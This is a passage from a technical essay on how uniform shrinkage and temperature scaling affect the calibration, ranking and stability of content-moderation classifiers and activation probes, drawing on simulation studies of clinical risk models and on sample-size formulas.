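| Comment | Original linear predictor | Original probability | Shrunken linear predictor | Shrunken probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently abusive | 2.5 | 92% | 1.98 | 88% |
| Borderline | 0.2 | 55% | 0.06 | 51% |
| Probably harmless | −3.0 | 4.7% | −2.61 | 6.9% |

The first two comments shift by a similar number of percentage points, but the shift matters more for the confident one. Its odds of being abusive fall from about 12 to 1 to about 7 to 1, so the predicted error rate for comments like it is much higher. The borderline comment stays close to 50%. Shrinkage moves every comment's predicted probability towards 34%.

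### Why the order cannot change

Take any two comments, i and j, with original linear predictors L_i and L_j. Shrinkage turns these into S × L_i + c and S × L_j + c, where c is the same for both because it depends only on the two intercepts and S. (In the example it is −0.11.) Subtracting one from the other gives

difference after shrinkage = S × (L_i − L_j)

If S is positive, this difference has the same sign as L_i − L_j, so whichever comment scored higher before still scores higher. Ties remain ties. The function that converts a linear predictor into a probability always increases, so the probabilities keep this order too. (The heuristic formula can return a negative number, when LR is smaller than p. Using that number would turn the ranking upside down, and nobody should.)

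Uniform shrinkage doesn't change the order of the predictions, so the AUROC stays exactly the same. In all 60 clinical scenarios that Van Calster and colleagues simulated, the shrunken models had the same C-statistics as the unshrunken ones "by design".

The same goes for decisions at a matched flag rate. If a platform flags the 200 highest-scoring posts of the day, shrinkage leaves the same 200 at the top. Each threshold t on the original probabilities also has a counterpart t* on the shrunken ones that flags the same comments:

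log(t*/(1 − t*)) = S × log(t/(1 − t)) + c

In the ten-feature example, a threshold of 90% on the original model is equivalent to a threshold of 85% on the shrunken one.

Suppose two teams trained the earlier pair of classifiers on different samples. Each classifier flags 200 of 10,000 posts, and 150 posts are on both lists. Each team estimates its own shrinkage factor, perhaps 0.83 for one and 0.70 for the other. Neither factor changes which 200 posts a classifier flags, so the lists still have 150 posts in common, however well the teams estimated their factors.

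Uniform shrinkage also leaves the cosine similarity of the two classifiers' coefficients unchanged, because the shrinkage factors change only the length of the coefficient vectors, which cosine similarity ignores. The same is true of the weighted cosine of Ying and colleagues. If Wehner and Fritz had shrunk each of their ten toxicity probes by its own factor, the mean cosine between them would still have been 0.25.

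Uniform shrinkage does little for a review queue, or for a first-stage filter that passes a set share of posts to a slower model. It multiplies every coefficient by the same factor, so it preserves every error that a small sample causes in the features' relative weights. Correcting those errors takes a method that can shrink some coefficients more than others.

### Fixed thresholds

Shrinkage does change decisions when a platform acts at a set probability, as many do, for instance by removing anything above 90%. The confidently abusive comment in the table drops from 92% to 88%, so it would no longer be removed. Under the same bell curve, the original model would remove about 140 of every 10,000 reported comments at that threshold, and the shrunken model about 50.

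The platform could get the same 50 removals by leaving the coefficients alone and raising the threshold to about 94%. So if two teams' classifiers disagree about fewer comments after shrinkage, we need to check whether they also flag fewer. The two-feature models from the forum's two teams, discussed earlier, show how misleading the number of disagreements can be. For the table, we multiply both models' coefficients by 0.83 and adjust each intercept so that the model's average prediction over the four comments stays the same.

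| Comment | Team A, before → after | Team B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| No insults, addresses nobody | 5% → 7% | 4% → 6% |
| One insult, addresses a user | 29% → 31% | 33% → 34% |
| Two insults, addresses nobody | 35% → 36% | 20% → 22% |
| Three insults, addresses a user | 82% → 77% | 75% → 70% |

At a fixed threshold of 30%, the original models disagree about two of the four comments. The shrunken models disagree about only one, but this apparent gain in stability comes with a change in what is flagged. Team A's model now flags three comments instead of two, because its probability for the comment with one insult has risen above 30%. If each model instead flags its two highest-scoring comments, the shrunken models disagree about the same two comments as the original models. The average gap between the teams' probabilities falls only slightly, from 6.9 to 6.3 percentage points, because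 most of it comes from differences in the relative weights the teams' models give to the features.

Shrinkage can also create disagreement at a fixed threshold. Suppose both teams' models give a comment a linear predictor of 3.2, or a probability of 96%, so both teams remove it at a threshold of 0.9. If one team shrinks by a factor S of 0.83 and the other by 0.67, then, ignoring the intercepts, the probabilities fall to 94% and 89%. Only the first team now removes the comment, because the two teams estimated S differently.

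Shrinkage can still help when two samples produce models that are overconfident to different degrees. At a threshold of 0.9, for example, one model might remove 140 comments and the other 300. If each team knew its model's best factor, shrinkage would correct the overconfidence in both models and bring the two totals closer together. Teams have to estimate the factor, so the benefit depends on how closely the estimate follows the best factor from one sample to the next.

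### Temperature scaling under another name

Temperature scaling, a method used in machine learning, is nearly identical to uniform shrinkage. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that neural networks had become more accurate over the preceding decade but also overconfident. They corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw output scores (its logits) by one number T, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. In a two-class classifier, the logit is the linear predictor, so dividing by T is the same as multiplying by S = 1/T. The forum's factor of 0.83 corresponds to a temperature of 1.2.

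Temperature scaling has no separate intercept. Platt scaling, an older method, has one and converts a score z into the probability for a linear predictor of az + b. Uniform shrinkage is therefore Platt scaling with a = S and b equal to the intercept change, −0.11 in the example. Temperature scaling never moves a comment across a 50% threshold, because it leaves a linear predictor of 0 unchanged, but shrinkage with a refitted intercept moves a comment from 51% to 48%. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only method that applies a linear formula to the logits and never changes the predicted class.

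Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the method for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace it to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox. Cox estimated the same multiplier to test whether probabilities were well calibrated. A value between 0 and 1 meant that the "probabilities vary too much". Medical researchers still use versions of this test, including the calibration slope. Researchers in clinical statistics and machine learning derived the same correction from this formula.

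Temperature scaling and uniform shrinkage estimate the factor differently. For temperature scaling, a researcher freezes the trained classifier and picks the temperature that makes the labels of held-out examples most probable. Fitting the temperature to the training sample would not change a maximum likelihood model, because its calibration slope on that sample is always 1. For uniform shrinkage, the heuristic formula and the bootstrap instead estimate overfitting from the training sample, so the researcher can use every label to fit the model.

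With plenty of labels, setting some aside is the more direct approach, because it measures the slope on new cases and doesn't rely on a theory about how the model overfits. In Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. The error fell from 6.6 to 1.8 percentage points for a classifier of film reviews, tuned on 872 held-out examples, and from 8.0 to 4.1 points for a classifier of news articles, tuned on 2,259.

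The forum has only 200 labels. If it held out 50, and the linear predictors had the spread assumed above, the estimated factor would have a standard error of about 0.3, so an estimate of 0.83 would be compatible with anything from severe overfitting to none. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take roughly 400 fresh labels, twice the training sample. Mattei and Loureiro also warn that a classifier may make no mistakes on a small held-out set, in which case the best-fitting temperature is zero and scaling makes every prediction completely certain. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding a mild penalty.

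A platform in this position has good reason to prefer the bootstrap. It could also choose temperature scaling for a classifier it did not train, because the method requires only the scores and some labels.

### When moderation needs the probability

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models that check users' prompts and chatbots' replies for harm. Each model's probability was calculated from the scores it gave to words such as "safe" and "unsafe". Three of the models, including Llama-Guard3, made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. The average calibration error was 14.4 percentage points for the best model on prompts and 11.4 for the best on replies. These were the leading open models of 2024, and their overconfidence may not come from small samples, but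 the results show that a harm classifier that reports 95% confidence can have a very different chance of being right.

Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked better for replies, while contextual calibration worked better for prompts. Contextual calibration doesn't need a labelled validation set, which a moderation team may not have. The study excluded commercial moderation services because their scores can't be read directly as probabilities. A forum can convert such scores into probabilities by fitting a logistic regression to them, but that regression may overfit.

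Poor calibration does a platform the most harm when the probability decides who handles a post. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that should hand a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. A forum might likewise remove reported comments above 90%, send those between 30% and 90% to a moderator and leave the rest. With the original ten-feature model, about 140 of every 10,000 reported comments are removed without human review. About 9 of those removals are mistakes if the model's probabilities are right, and about 15 if the shrunken probabilities are right. Shrinkage would send around 90 of the 140 to a moderator instead. It would also move some comments across the 30% line, and the two changes together would increase the moderators' queue from about 3,950 to about 4,140.

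Calibration also matters when a platform combines scores from different classifiers, because the proof that shrinkage preserves order applies only within a single classifier. Suppose moderators work through one queue, sorted by probability, of posts scored by either a harassment classifier or a threat classifier. The threat classifier, trained on very few examples, gives one post a linear predictor of 3, which is a probability of 95%. The harassment classifier gives another post 2.5, or 92%. If the best shrinkage factors are 0.5 for the threat classifier and 0.83 for the harassment classifier, and the intercept changes are small, the probabilities become 82% and 89%, and the harassment post moves ahead. Without shrinkage, posts scored by the classifier with the fewest labels would tend to rank too high, because that classifier is the most overconfident.

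## Whether uniform shrinkage stabilises clinical risk models

Two teams that shrink their classifiers will get more similar probabilities if each team's estimated factor is close to the best factor for its own training sample. Clinical statisticians have tested these estimates on simulated patients, because a simulation can supply any number of training samples and the best factor for each. The estimates do well on average, but they tend to be higher for samples whose best factor is lower. A sample that needs heavy shrinkage therefore often produces an estimate close to 1, which shrinks the coefficients very little.

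### Sixty simulated scenarios

Van Calster and colleagues ran one of the most thorough of these tests. They varied the number of events per variable, the number of training cases in the rarer class divided by the number of candidate features. The forum with 60 abusive comments among 200, and 10 features, has 6 events per variable. An old rule of thumb is to have at least 10. Van Calster and colleagues consider the rule too simple, but the ratio is a rough measure of how small a sample is for a given model.

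They simulated 60 scenarios by combining:

- 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 events per variable
- five real predictors, ten real predictors, or five real and five useless ones
- predictors that were uncorrelated or had pairwise correlations of 0.5
- an event rate of 10% or 50%

For each scenario they created a population of a million patients and drew 1,000 training samples from it. They fitted a logistic regression to each sample, shrank its coefficients in several ways, and measured the calibration slope of every version on another million patients. With so many test patients, almost all the variation in the slopes comes from the training samples.

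Shrinkage improved the slopes on average, and the bootstrap factor usually brought the median closest to 1. But in most scenarios shrinkage made the slopes vary more from sample to sample. The increase was largest with few events per variable and weakly correlated predictors. Most methods reduced the variation only when there were ten highly correlated real predictors.

A method can therefore do better on average and worse on spread. To combine the two, Van Calster and colleagues took the logarithm of each slope, so that half the ideal value counts as much as double, and calculated the root mean square distance from the ideal. A perfect method would score 0, and a method whose slopes were always wrong by a factor of two would score 0.69. These are the scores for five real, uncorrelated predictors and an event rate of 50%:

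| Events per variable | Patients in training sample | No shrinkage | Heuristic factor | Bootstrap factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.71 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

(The caption to these results gives the correlation between predictors as 0, but the main text gives it as 0.5. The caption is probably right, because the scores for ridge and lasso fit the pattern that the paper describes for uncorrelated predictors.)

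With 30 patients, 15 of whom had the event, calibration was worse with the heuristic factor than with no shrinkage, and better with the bootstrap factor. Negative values of the heuristic factor may explain much of this. In samples this small, LR can easily fall below the number of features, which gives the shrunken model a negative slope. Van Calster and colleagues counted such slopes as 0.01, which is 4.6 from the ideal slope of 1 on the log scale. If one sample in eight had a negative slope, those samples alone would produce a score of about 1.6.

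The bootstrap factor had a better combined score than no shrinkage in all 60 scenarios. Firth's correction, a mild penalty, was the only other method that did. So the extra spread did not cancel the improvement in the average, at least for the bootstrap. The improvement was small in larger samples, where there was little overfitting to correct.

### Why the estimate moves the wrong way

For each training sample, Van Calster and colleagues also compared how much each method shrank the coefficients with how much shrinkage the model needed. For both kinds of uniform shrinkage, the two amounts were typically negatively correlated. Hans van Houwelingen, one of the two statisticians behind the heuristic formula, had been surprised to find in a small simulation in 2001 that the estimated shrinkage factors could be "quite off the mark" and negatively correlated with the best ones.

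The effect on the spread of the slopes follows from a short calculation. Let s be the calibration slope of the unshrunken model from one training sample, which is also the best factor for that model, and let S be the factor the modeller estimates. Shrinkage divides the slope by S, so

slope after shrinkage = s / S

log(slope after shrinkage) = log s − log S

Over many training samples, the variance of this difference is

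var(log s) + var(log S) − 2 × cov(log s, log S)

If S were the same in every sample, the last two terms would be zero, and shrinkage would move the slopes closer to 1 on average without changing their spread on the log scale. Because S is estimated, the second term increases that spread. A positive covariance offsets this increase only if it exceeds half of var(log S), and a negative covariance increases the spread further. Suppose the standard deviations of log s and log S are 0.30 and 0.10. The standard deviation of the log slope after shrinkage is then 0.26 if their correlation is 0.5, 0.32 if it is zero, and 0.36 if it is −0.5.

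The correlation tends to be negative because the same accidents of sampling affect both s and S. Suppose two teams each label 200 reported comments and fit the same 10 features. By chance, Team A's comments are unusually clear-cut, so the features seem to predict abuse better than they really do. The fitted coefficients are much too large, and the model needs heavy shrinkage. But the model also fits its training sample very well, which raises LR and brings the heuristic factor, 1 − p/LR, closer to 1. The bootstrap has a similar problem, because it resamples the same clear-cut comments. Team B's comments happen to be less clear-cut, so its coefficients are only slightly too large and its LR is lower. With invented numbers:

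| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before shrinkage (the best factor) | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| LR | 80 | 50 |
| Estimated factor, 1 − 10/LR | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Slope after shrinkage | 0.74 | 1.13 |

Shrinkage improves the average slope from 0.78 to 0.93, but Team A's model received the least shrinkage even though it needed the most. Team B's slope rose from 1.4 times Team A's to 1.5 times.

This matters if the forum removes every comment whose predicted probability of abuse is above 90%. The figures below assume that both teams gave the features the right relative weights, that 30% of reported comments are abusive, and that the true linear predictors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.2. Before shrinkage, the forum would remove about 290 of every 10,000 reported comments using Team A's model and about 65 using Team B's. After shrinkage, it would remove about 175 and 13.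 With the best shrinkage factors, it would remove about 33 using either model. Shrinkage therefore narrows the gap between the teams from about 225 comments to about 160, but increases the ratio from more than four to more than ten.

Van Calster and colleagues also give a real example, a 2005 model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers had 1,066 patients and set 312 aside at random for testing. They considered 52 candidate parameters on the other 754 patients, 191 of whom had cancer, and kept 12 predictors. The calibration slope on the test patients was 1.09, which means the predictions were slightly too close to the average, although most statisticians would expect serious overfitting with only 3.7 events per variable and so much selection. Applying the heuristic shrinkage factor of 0.89 would have moved the slope further from 1, to 1.09/0.89 = 1.22. Only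 75 of the test patients had cancer, so the estimate of 1.09 is uncertain and the true slope may have been below 1.

### How uncertain the factor is in one dataset

A team with real data can see how much the slope varies between bootstrap models, although it cannot compare its estimate with the best factor. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, examined this variation for three linear regressions. Two used seven predictors to predict systolic blood pressure a year later, one in people with no other illnesses and the other in people with some. The third predicted children's lung function from four predictors. They drew 1,000 bootstrap samples for each model, then repeated this with fewer people.

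| Model | People | Mean S | Range of the middle 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, no other illness | 262 | 0.94 | 0.77 to 1.18 |
| Same model | 100 | 0.82 | 0.52 to 1.27 |
| Same model | 50 | 0.78 | 0.43 to 1.21 |
| Blood pressure, other illnesses | 253 | 0.98 | 0.87 to 1.10 |
| Same model | 50 | 0.84 | 0.52 to 1.10 |
| Children's lung function | 654 | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.04 |

The range widens as the mean factor falls, so the uncertainty is greatest where the most shrinkage is needed. The range also depends on the strength of the predictors, as well as the sample size. The first blood pressure model explained 23% of the variation in its outcome, the second 56%, and the lung model 81%. Even with 20 children, the range for the lung model was only about 0.9 to 1.1. Riley and colleagues note that models of yes-or-no outcomes usually score much lower on the corresponding measure, so most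 clinical risk models are more like the first blood pressure model.

To see how this would affect patients' predictions, they applied both ends of the range to the first model and compared the results. With 262 people, using 1.18 instead of 0.77 changed most predictions by less than 8 mmHg, and only seven people's by more than 10 mmHg. With 50 people, using 1.21 instead of 0.43 changed ten people's predictions by more than 10 mmHg, and three of them by more than 15 mmHg.

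Each of the 1,000 values is the slope of one bootstrap model, so the range of 0.43 to 1.21 mainly indicates how much the best factor differs between models fitted to samples of 50 patients. The bootstrap factor is the average of these values and differs less, so two teams with 50 patients each should not be expected to choose factors as far apart as 0.43 and 1.21. Pate and colleagues found that, in many of their simulated scenarios, the bootstrap factor varied much less from sample to sample than the best factor did. Two teams using the bootstrap would therefore tend to shrink their models by similar amounts, even if only one was badly overfitted. The models' slopes would be better on average, but most of the difference between the two slopes would remain.

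### Bias in the two estimates

An estimate can also be biased, meaning wrong on average, which would affect every team in the same way. Pate and colleagues measured this bias in about 14,000 randomly generated scenarios, with up to 30 predictors and between 100 and 5,000 patients. They drew 250 training samples for each scenario. The median size of the bias was 0.032 for the heuristic factor and 0.007 for the bootstrap factor.

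The heuristic factor tended to be too low when the model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients, was below about 0.73, and too high when the AUROC was above that. In scenarios with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.85, it was too high by 0.10 on average, and by almost 0.4 in the worst cases. Pate and colleagues warn that the turning point of 0.73 probably depends on how they generated their data. But many harmful-content classifiers have an AUROC well above 0.8, and for these the heuristic factor will probably shrink too little.

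Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, explain why the heuristic formula is inaccurate at high AUROCs. In logistic regression, the information a case provides about the coefficients is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability. This is 0.25 for a case at 50% but only about 0.05 for one at 95%. The formula works well if these values are similar for all cases. A model that separates the classes well gives many cases probabilities near 0% or 100%, so the values differ widely and the formula underestimates the overfitting.

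The bootstrap factor is not always the better choice. Pate and colleagues tried both on records of 20,413 intensive care patients, 17% of whom developed acute kidney injury. They drew 1,000 training samples of each size, fitted a model with 10 predictors to each sample, and found the factor each model needed by testing it on all the patients. The table gives the averages.

| Patients in training sample | Heuristic factor | Bootstrap factor | Factor needed |
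|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 250 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

In samples of up to 500 patients, the heuristic factor was closer on average. This model's AUROC was about 0.69, and in a second set of simulations Pate and colleagues found that the bootstrap factor tends to be too high when the AUROC is low. But the heuristic factor was much less dependable in single samples. With 100 patients, the middle 95% of the differences between the two estimates (bootstrap minus heuristic) ran from −0.22 to 1.01. At a difference of 1.01, the heuristic factor was almost certainly negative. Pate and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, but add that it guarantees nothing in a single small dataset.

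### The chance of an acceptable slope

For a doctor using a risk model, having a calibration slope close to 1 matters more than how much the slope would have differed in other samples. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler therefore measure the probability of acceptable performance, defined here as the chance that a model's slope lies between 0.85 and 1.15. This probability is higher when the average slope is closer to 1 and when slopes vary less between samples.

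The simulations used models with an AUROC of 0.7 and an event rate of 10%, with training samples just large enough to give a median slope of 0.9 without shrinkage. For models with 4 predictors, the slope was acceptable only 54% of the time, compared with 73% for models with 12. Models with few predictors did worse because they reach a median of 0.9 with fewer patients, so their slopes vary more.

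Applying the bootstrap factor brought the median slope close to 1 and improved the chance of an acceptable one. With 6 predictors, the chance rose only from 60% to 65%, because the extra spread cancelled much of the gain. The gains were larger with more predictors. In a second simulation, Pavlou and colleagues chose the sample size so that models without shrinkage would have an 80% chance of an acceptable slope. For 10 predictors this took 2,460 patients, compared with about 2,000 when shrinkage was used.

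They found the same pattern in records of 16,679 patients who had heart valve surgery, 7% of whom died in hospital. They repeatedly drew training samples of 2,250 or 2,740 patients, fitted 11 predictors and tested each model on the remaining patients. Shrinkage made the slopes vary more, but it brought them closer to 1 on average and made more of them acceptable.

In *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, Martin, Riley and colleagues (2021) simulated eight scenarios with 10 predictors each. They drew 500 training samples per scenario, using the smallest sample size that current guidance allows. In the first scenario, 20% of patients had the event. Without shrinkage, the median slope was 0.87, and 95% of slopes lay between 0.68 and 1.12. The bootstrap factor raised the median to 0.98 but widened the range to 0.75–1.32.

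The second range is wider, but its centre is closer to the ideal value of 1. If the logarithms of the slopes are normally distributed, these figures imply that about 56% of the unshrunken models had a slope between 0.85 and 1.15, compared with about 71% of the shrunken ones. Some of the widening is due to scale, since dividing every slope by 0.9 makes any range 11% wider. On the log scale, which removes this effect, the bootstrap factor widened the range by a modest 5% to 13% in the eight scenarios. The root mean square error of the slope was consistently lower with shrinkage than without it.

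### Whether to shrink in small samples

Statisticians draw different advice from these results. Riley and colleagues recommend shrinkage mainly for samples large enough that the expected factor is at least 0.9, when there is little to correct. Van Calster and colleagues say that with a small sample it may be better not to build a model, or to discard many of the predictors before looking at the data. Both are responding to earlier, more optimistic advice, including a 2012 study of survival models which suggested that, with care, ridge or lasso could produce an acceptable model from as few as 2.5 events per variable. Van Calster and colleagues say their own results do not support this.

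Pavlou and colleagues recommend some form of shrinkage unless the model has very few predictors. But they would calculate the sample size as if no shrinkage were planned, so that nobody uses shrinkage as a reason to collect less data. Martin and colleagues also recommend shrinkage for datasets that meet the minimum size, and want modellers to report how much the shrinkage factor and the model's performance vary between bootstrap samples.

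Other studies focus more on which method to use. *To tune or not to tune* (2021) reports that the best ridge penalty varies widely between small samples, even when chosen by a hypothetical modeller who knows every patient's true risk. *Think before you shrink* (2023) tests alternatives to the standard methods on samples of 50 and 200 people.

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because two separate decisions are involved. The first is whether a small sample can support a model that is fit for use, and the studies broadly agree that shrinkage cannot make up for too little data. The second is whether to shrink a model that will be used anyway. Here the evidence favours the bootstrap factor, which beat no shrinkage on the combined score in all of Van Calster and colleagues' scenarios, including those with 3 events per variable. The heuristic factor is a worse choice in very small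 samples. Instead of fitting a regression, a platform with 30 labels could give a language model the written policy and use the labels to check the results.

### The spread of one case's predicted risk

The calibration slope is one number for a whole model, so it is little help in judging whether two models agree on a particular case. Two models can both have a slope of 1 even though one gives a comment a 20% probability of being harmful and the other gives it 60%, because they weight the features differently. The spread of each case's predictions across models is a more direct test of the first premise, that shrunken models differ from each other less than unshrunken ones do.

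A fixed factor below 1 reduces this spread on the scale of the linear predictor. If every team multiplies its coefficients by 0.8, their linear predictors for a given comment differ by 20% less, ignoring changes in the intercept. For a borderline comment, the probabilities also move closer together. For example, linear predictors of −0.5 and 0.5 give probabilities of 38% and 62% before shrinkage, and 40% and 60% after.

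For a comment that is almost certainly harmless, shrinkage can move the predicted probabilities further apart. Linear predictors of −4 and −3 correspond to probabilities of 1.8% and 4.7%. Shrinking them to −3.2 and −2.4 gives 3.9% and 8.3%. The linear predictors are closer together, but they have moved to a steeper part of the curve that converts them into probabilities.

Simulations of uniform shrinkage have mostly measured the slope, and Martin and colleagues say that they studied overall performance, not the stability of individual risks. Riley and Collins measured stability more directly, using a bootstrap procedure. For a model with uniform shrinkage, fitted to 752 patients of whom 53 died, the bootstrap models' predictions differed from the original model's by an average of 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the lasso. This suggests that the two methods are about equally stable,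 but comparing them with each other can't show how much more stable either is than a model without shrinkage.

A rough calculation can fill some of the gap. Think of a model's coefficients as an arrow, as in the definition of cosine similarity. A new training sample changes both the arrow's length and its direction. If the features are uncorrelated and have the same spread, LR is roughly proportional to the square of the arrow's length. A longer arrow therefore gets a heuristic factor closer to 1, and shrinkage makes differences in length larger:

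- a small change along the arrow becomes 1 + p/LR times as large
- a small change at right angles to it becomes 1 − p/LR times as large

For the forum's model with 10 features and an LR of 60, these multipliers are 1.17 and 0.83. The first is another reason why calibration slopes can vary more after shrinkage, since the slope depends heavily on the arrow's length. But only one of the ten directions runs along the arrow, and the other nine are at right angles to it. If sampling error is equally large in every direction, the total variance of the coefficients falls by about 24%, which reduces the typical error by 13%. With only two features and the same multipliers, the total variance would rise slightly. The bootstrap factor varies less from sample to sample than the heuristic factor, so it should increase the differences in length by less, or even reduce them.

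The benefit varies between comments. Under the same assumptions, the standard deviation of the linear predictor falls by about 17% for a comment with an average score. It falls by only about 3% for a comment that scores in the top 1%, where errors in the length of the coefficient vector matter much more. A forum that removes comments scoring above 90% would therefore get the least extra stability for the comments it is most likely to remove.

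## When coefficients outnumber labels

Every clinical model in those simulations had more patients than coefficients, but activation probes often have more coefficients than labels. Wu and Wei's simplest probe on a model with 7 billion parameters has 3,584 coefficients, and a moderation team might have 500 labels. Uniform shrinkage starts from an ordinary maximum likelihood fit, which does not exist for that many coefficients and so few labels.

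### Separation

Suppose that, in a tiny sample, every harmless comment contains at most one insult and every abusive comment contains at least two. A model with the linear predictor k × (insults − 1.5) then classifies the whole sample correctly for any positive k. With k = 1, a comment with two insults gets a 62% probability of being abusive. This rises to 73% with k = 2 and 99.3% with k = 10. A larger k always makes the recorded labels more probable, so no finite k fits best.

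Statisticians call this separation. Candès and Sur (2018) explain in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* that a finite estimate exists only if the two classes overlap, meaning that every possible weighting puts at least one example on the wrong side. There is also no finite estimate if a weighting makes no mistakes but leaves some examples exactly on the boundary.

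With 500 texts and 3,584 activations per text, some weighting of the activations will almost certainly separate the harmful texts from the harmless ones perfectly, even if the labels were assigned at random. Giving each text a chosen score means solving 500 equations in 3,584 unknowns, which is possible unless some texts are duplicates or their activations are otherwise linearly dependent.

Separation can also occur when labels outnumber coefficients. The information theorist Thomas Cover showed that, for coin-toss labels in large samples, the classes almost always overlap if there are fewer than half as many coefficients as examples, and almost never overlap if there are more. Candès and Sur extended this limit to features that predict the label, assuming the features are normally distributed. The limit falls as the features become more informative, because the classes are then further apart.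 It also falls when one class is rare. If 10% of examples are harmful and the features don't predict the label, the limit is 0.255 coefficients per example, or about 128 coefficients for 500 labels. In simulations with 4,000 examples, a finite estimate always existed below 0.24 coefficients per example and never above 0.28.

Software will often return coefficients anyway. The solver keeps increasing their size until it reaches its iteration limit or the improvement becomes too small to detect, so their final size depends mainly on when it stops. Shrinking them by 20% leaves their size just as arbitrary.

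### Why neither estimate of the factor works

The heuristic factor is 1 − p/LR, and LR has a ceiling. With 250 harmful and 250 harmless texts, a model with only an intercept gives every label a probability of one half, so its log-likelihood is −500 × ln 2. No model can have a log-likelihood above 0. LR is twice the difference, so

LR ≤ 2 × 500 × ln 2 = 693

S ≤ 1 − 3584/693 = −4.2

Multiplying the coefficients by a factor of −4.2 would reverse the ranking and make the predictions more extreme. If only 10% of the texts were harmful, the ceiling on LR would be 325 and the factor would be about −10.

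With more labels, the formula can give a plausible shrinkage factor that is still wrong. For 5,000 balanced labels, the ceiling rises to 6,931 and the factor for a separated sample is 0.48. But the model has 3,584 coefficients, more than half the number of labels, so by Cover's result even coin-toss labels would almost certainly be separated and would produce the same 0.48, when the best factor for a model trained on them is 0.

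The bootstrap also fails, because a resample contains only texts from the original sample. Any weighting that separates the classes in the original also separates them in the resample, so none of the 200 refits has a finite solution. The slopes that the bootstrap averages then depend on where the solver stops, since doubling a refit's coefficients halves its slope.

The bootstrap can fail even when the original sample has a finite fit. A resample of 500 texts contains only about 316 different ones, and the duplicates do nothing to prevent separation. With 200 useless features and 500 balanced labels, the original sample would usually have a finite fit, because 200 is less than half of 500. But 200 is more than half of 316, so nearly every resample would have no finite fit.

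Problems with the heuristic factor start well before this point. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2025), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a clinical prediction model*, simulated a 10-coefficient model of complications in pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy disorder, using 1,000 training samples of 75 women. After heuristic shrinkage, the average calibration slope was 1.17, but 95% of the slopes lay between −5.06 and 7.58. The AUROC ranged from 0.33 to 0.74, compared with 0.60 to 0.73 without shrinkage. Uniform shrinkage cannot change an AUROC unless the factor is zero or negative, so the values below 0.5 almost certainly come from models whose rankings were reversed by a negative factor.

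### How many labels the clinical formula asks for

Clinical researchers can check before collecting data whether a sample will be large enough. Riley and colleagues derived the usual formula in 2019 by turning the heuristic factor around, and Pavlou and colleagues give it as

n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

Here n is the number of training examples, p is the number of candidate coefficients and S is the calibration slope the modeller wants on average, usually 0.9. R² is the Cox-Snell measure of fit, 1 − e^(−LR/n), which expresses how much the features improve the fit per example. Its maximum is 0.75 when the classes are balanced, and lower otherwise. The modeller has to guess the R² the model will achieve on new data. The formula divides this guess by S because a model fits its own training sample better than new data.

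For 10 features, an R² of 0.2 and a target slope of 0.9:

n = 10 / (−0.1 × ln(1 − 0.222)) = 10 / 0.0251 = 398

The answer is proportional to p, so a probe with 3,584 coefficients and the same R² would need about 143,000 labels.

According to the formula, a stronger model needs fewer labels. With balanced classes and bell-shaped scores, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to an R² of about 0.44, which lowers the requirement to about 150 labels for 10 features and 53,000 for the probe. But the heuristic factor's error at high AUROCs carries over to the formula, so these figures are too low. Pavlou and colleagues found that the sample has to be at least 20% larger than the formula suggests at an AUROC of 0.80, 50% larger at 0.85 and 100% larger at 0.90. In one of their examples, with 24 predictors and an AUROC of 0.89, the formula gives a sample size of 620 patients. At that size the average slope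 was 0.80, and reaching 0.9 required 1,310 patients.

Doubling the figures for an AUROC of 0.90 gives about 300 labels for the 10-feature model and more than 100,000 for the probe. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler's more refined correction replaces the expected AUROC in the formula with a lower one. For 10 predictors and an event rate of 10%, it lowers an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.804, which raises the required sample size by 42%.

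### How many labels probes need in practice

Researchers train useful probes on far fewer labels than this. The most systematic evidence comes from Wu and Wei, who trained probes on 20 language models using between 32 and 1 million labels. They built six datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the first text is a question about which printer makes passable "twenty pound notes", and the second is the same question about "stage money" notes.

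They measured each probe's error as 1 − AUROC, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 0. As labels accumulate, the error falls from 0.5 towards a floor that depends on the size of the language model:

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × B / (B + D × √N)

D is the number of labels, N is the language model's size in billions of parameters, and B is a constant for the task and model family. For telling true statements from false ones with the Qwen2.5 family, B is about 3,400 and the floor is 0.15 × N^(−0.22). On that task, the formula is typically off by 0.03 and at worst by 0.115.

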